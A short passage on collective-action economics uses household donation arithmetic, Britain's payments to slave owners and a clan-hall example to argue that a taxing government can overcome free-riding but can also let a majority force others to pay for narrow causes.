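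But each household would rather let the others pay. If one keeps its £100 while the other 99 contribute, it ends up with £298 (its £100 plus care it values at £198), compared with £200 if it pays. Social pressure might prevent this in a group as small as Boehm's bands, but Forethought doubts that it would work among millions. Forethought prefers a government that can tax people for causes they vote for, and warns against dividing power among so many independent owners or states that nobody can make them contribute. Citizens would then have to keep that government honest, which requires them to resist it together, as in Weingast's game.

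Britain's payment to slave owners worked similarly. Few taxpayers acting alone would have paid to free anyone, but Parliament could make them all contribute.

The argument depends on what people want. Someone who always gives 2 per cent of their income to good causes won't give more because others do. Spreading wealth can even reduce giving. Suppose each household has no use for more than £900 and values a pound of care at only half a penny, too little for joint giving to be worth a sacrifice. One household with the whole £100,000 would keep £900 and give away £99,100, while a hundred households with £1,000 each would give away only £100 apiece, or £10,000 in total.

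People may also prefer a narrower cause. Suppose sixty of the original hundred households belong to one clan, and each values a pound spent on a clan hall at 10p. If all sixty give a pound to the hall, each gets £6 of value, compared with £2 if the whole village gives a pound each to care. The sixty would rather build the hall, and if they control the village's taxes, they can make the other forty pay for it too.
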